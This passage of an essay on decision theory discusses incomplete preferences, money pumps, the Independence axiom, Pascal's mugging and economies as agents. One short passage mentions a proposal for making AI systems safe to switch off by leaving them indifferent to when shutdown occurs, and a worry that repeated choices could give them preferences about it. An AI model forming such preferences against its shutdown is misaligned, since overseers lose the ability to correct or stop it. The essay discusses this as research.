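When such an agent learns something about its own preferences, it adds a comparison, such as "a is at least as good as b". Its new ranking is the smallest one that contains the old ranking and the new comparison and obeys the axioms. The agent accepts whatever follows from the two together and leaves all other comparisons open.

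The heir prefers the piano with £50 to the piano alone, and has no preference between the letters and either of these. If ties are excluded, there are three ways to complete the ranking.

| Complete ranking, best first | If the heir chooses the letters over the piano with £50 | If the heir chooses the piano with £50 over the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Piano with £50, piano, letters | ruled out | still possible |
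| Piano with £50, letters, piano | ruled out | still possible |
| Letters, piano with £50, piano | still possible | ruled out |

Suppose the heir has the piano and the £50, and swaps them for the letters. If this choice adds a comparison, only the last ranking is still possible, so the heir must also prefer the letters to the piano alone. When a cousin later offers just the piano for the letters, the heir will refuse, and so avoid ending up with the piano they started with but without the £50. If they had turned down the first swap, two rankings would still be possible, and they would still have no preference between the letters and the piano alone.

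Blume and colleagues prove that we can represent this process as ordinary updating. In their model, each state specifies both how the world is and which complete ranking is the agent's. A new comparison rules out the states whose ranking conflicts with it, much as the weather forecast ruled out some possibilities. A single utility function defined on the outcomes in this larger model can stay fixed throughout.

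The theorem doesn't favour the view that people learn what they already value, although the two sound alike. The mathematics is the same whether the heir discovered a love of letters or tossed a coin and decided to stand by the result. The theorem covers only agents whose preferences have no circles, so the taxi passenger would have to give something up before it applied. Blume and colleagues leave decisions over time to later work, so they don't settle whether taking the letters on Monday should count as a comparison.

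### Whether earlier choices bind

The heir could avoid the loss by following a less demanding rule, which is never to choose anything they rank below an option they turned down earlier. After giving up the piano and £50, they would refuse the piano alone, but they wouldn't need an opinion on how it compares with the letters. If another relative offered them the same two things next year, they could take the piano.

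In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a post about avoiding sure losses without completing one's preferences, a critic argues that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves just as if its preferences were complete, so the gap in its preferences has closed at the first step. The post's author replies that picking an option doesn't reveal a preference for it. Offered all three things, the heir might take the letters today and the piano with £50 if the same choice came up again, which someone who strictly preferred the letters would not do. The reply is correct about separate occasions, but the critic has a point about a single plan, since nobody watching the heir could tell a gap from a preference within it.

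The dispute matters in practice because one proposal for making AI systems safe to switch off depends on their having no preference between some courses of events in which people press the shutdown button at different times. The critic worries that repeated choices would give the systems such preferences.

Both rules make the heir's choice depend on the past. Another person with the same tastes, who had simply always owned the letters, could swap them for the piano without losing anything. *On The Independence Axiom* sets out a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond that explains what this involves. Hammond showed that an agent must obey Independence if it is dynamically consistent and if each of its choices depends only on what is still possible. The post concludes that an agent can violate Independence and still be safe from money pumps, provided that it lets the past count and keeps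 to its plans. (The post says the same of people who predict their later choices and plan around them, which is too optimistic, because the academic who paid the dean $20 did exactly that.)

Gustafsson's objection that resolute people choose against everything they now care about doesn't apply to the heir. The heir has no preference between the letters and the piano, so refusing the piano doesn't go against anything they want. More generally, the rule could make an agent act against a preference only if everything still on offer were worse than something it had turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming, it can foresee this and avoid turning that option down.

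The taxi passenger is in a worse position. Refusing the ride from San Jose to San Francisco means refusing something they want, unless they have stopped wanting it. Armstrong's approach therefore looks more defensible for an agent with gaps in its preferences than for one with circular preferences.

### Counting the muggers

Armstrong also lets an unlosing agent consider the choices it expects to face, and uses this to answer Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, each mugger has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of keeping his promise of 10¹⁸ happy days, and Pascal loses one happy day by paying him. Suppose Pascal expects to meet 5,000 muggers in his life. If he pays them all, the chance that at least one keeps his promise is about five in ten trillion, so he will almost certainly lose 5,000 happy days and get nothing in return.

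Now suppose that he expects to meet 10¹⁸ of them and that each one's honesty is independent of the others'. About 100 will keep their word. Pascal will give up 10¹⁸ days and receive about 10²⁰, with practically no risk of a net loss.

Armstrong thinks that an agent in the second situation should clearly pay. Defenders of expected utility would say that an agent should also pay in a single mugging, but an unlosing agent doesn't have to. If it expects only a few thousand muggers, it can refuse them all without any pointless loss. It behaves as if its utility were unbounded in worlds where it will meet a vast number of muggers and bounded in all others.

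Commenters pointed out that nobody could afford to pay so many muggers, unless they were so rich that the money hardly mattered. A more serious objection is that whether one mugger keeps his promise probably isn't independent of whether the others do. Suppose there is a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ that magic exists, and that if it does, one mugger in a hundred can use it. Each mugger still has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of keeping his promise. But if magic doesn't exist, none of them can, so Pascal will almost certainly lose everything he pays, however many he meets.

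This objection weakens the case for paying even in Armstrong's second situation, so it isn't a problem for an agent who wants to refuse. But the agent must decide which future gambles to count together. Pascal may meet only one mugger but thousands of other long shots, such as appeals to reduce very small risks of disaster. Whether he expects a few thousand gambles "like this one" or many more depends on how he groups them, and his preferences may not settle how to group them.

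### Stopping partway along a chain

*Puzzles for Some* takes a similar approach to the devil's offers, in which each ticket multiplies the length of your life by ten and your chance of getting it by 0.999. Its author would decide on each ticket by drawing a ball from an urn. If the ball is black, they take the ticket and draw again, and otherwise they stop. If nine tenths of the balls are black and the author replaces each ball after drawing it, they will take nine tickets on average and have about a 99.1% chance of surviving.

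The post's author finds this a good balance of risk and reward, but doesn't claim it would suit everyone. A commenter asks why it is better than deciding to take exactly nine tickets, which gives the same protection without a one in ten chance of taking none. The author concedes that a fixed number is probably better.

The commenter's main complaint applies to a fixed number too. Whoever stops is turning down a ticket that looks better, by their own standards, than the one they have. The author denies this, saying that they prefer longer lives to shorter ones but have no standing preferences between gambles. The next ticket would turn out better with some probability and worse with some probability, and they feel no need to sum this up in a single ranking. Another commenter replies that decision theory is supposed to tell us which gambles are worth taking, and that the author has abandoned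 this question rather than given a different answer to it.

The account of incomplete preferences offers a middle course. Suppose two utility functions represent the person's preferences. One is the bounded function from before, 1,000n / (n + 1,000) for a life of n years. The other counts the digits in n, so a life of one year scores 1 and a life of ten years scores 2. Death scores 0 on both. By the bounded function, it is best to stop at 6 tickets. By the digit count, it is equally good to stop at 998 or 999, and either is better than any other number.

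The two functions agree that the first six tickets are worth taking. From six to 998 tickets, each extra ticket is better by the digit count and worse by the bounded function, so the person has a gap. They can stop anywhere in this range without choosing an option that both functions rank below another available one, and they don't need a threshold to decide where.

Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma still applies. The person has to deny that the seventh ticket is better than the sixth, however much longer the prize might be, which is timidity by their definition. But the person may take the seventh ticket, whereas someone with only the bounded function must refuse it.

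Suppose the person stops at ten tickets. They have a reason to stop somewhere, because they want a long life and don't want to gamble it away, but they have no reason to prefer ten tickets to eleven. I don't think this makes stopping at ten irrational. A driver who has to refuel in the next hundred miles can sensibly stop at one service station even if it would also have been fine to drive on to the next.

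However, the driver's range depends on the size of the tank, while the person's depends on which utility functions we include. If we add one that simply counts years, every further ticket will be an improvement by that measure, and the range will have no upper end. So the limits of the range are still somewhat arbitrary.

If the choice to stop at ten tickets isn't binding, it is arbitrary but fairly harmless, since it commits the person to nothing about other gambles. If the choice adds the comparison "ten tickets are at least as good as eleven" to their preferences, Independence requires them to also rank a half chance of getting ten tickets at least as high as a half chance of getting eleven. They have then made a rule on the spot, with no better grounds than if they had made it in advance.

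One commenter suggests a better reason for stopping, which is that people want more years for a purpose. Someone who needs ten more years to finish a piece of work should take one ticket. This is a good answer for anyone who has such a purpose and little use for the years beyond it, but that person was never tempted by the rest of the chain and so needs no help resisting it.

A gap also gives power to whoever arranges the choices. If the devil offers tickets one at a time, the person may stop at ten, with a 1% chance of dying at once. If he instead offers to exchange six tickets for 900, they may accept because they have no preference between the two, which would raise their chance of dying at once to about 59%. Neither choice goes against their preferences or leads to a pointless loss. The rule against pointless losses stops a trader from taking the agent's money for nothing, but a trader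 who controls the order of the offers can still influence what the agent comes to want.

### An economy without a utility function

Anna Salamon, crediting Scott Garrabrant, suggests in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* that an economy may already pursue aims effectively without a fixed utility function. People in an economy want different things, and their influence over what it produces grows and shrinks with their wealth. Salamon notes that an economy also violates Independence, because someone who cares a lot about a possible event may spend money preparing for it and then have less influence if it doesn't happen.

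For example, suppose a merchant with 120 coins wants the town's only builders to build a harbour, and a landowner with 100 wants a road. The merchant can outbid the landowner, so the town gets a harbour. But if there is a chance of a flood, the merchant first spends 40 coins protecting a warehouse. If the year is dry, the merchant has only 80 left to bid, so the town gets a road. Adding the same chance of a flood to both options has reversed the town's ranking, which Independence forbids.

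Garrabrant makes a similar point with a married couple. If they had to choose between two cities, they would pick the husband's favourite, because he feels more strongly about it. But he may get a job in a third city that he would like much more, so they agree to move there if he gets it and to his wife's favourite if he doesn't. When the job falls through, they keep the agreement, although he got nothing out of it. We could make this fit Independence by treating "moving to the wife's favourite after he had a fair chance of the job" as a separate outcome, much as regret can explain away Allais's choices. But this only describes the couple's concern for fairness in the theory's terms, and gives them no reason to abandon that concern.

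Salamon presents the economy only as a possible example. She doesn't know how an economy could protect itself from armies, thieves and people who want to take over its central bank. But she also doesn't know how an expected-utility maximiser could stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind, so the two may be equally hard to keep intact.

The example is better evidence about groups than about individuals. The merchant and the landowner can each have a fixed utility function and obey Independence while the town does neither, because the balance of power between them changes. The town also gets much of its protection from its members, who look after their own money and can refuse bad trades. A single agent with unsettled preferences has no such members, unless we count its different desires as members.
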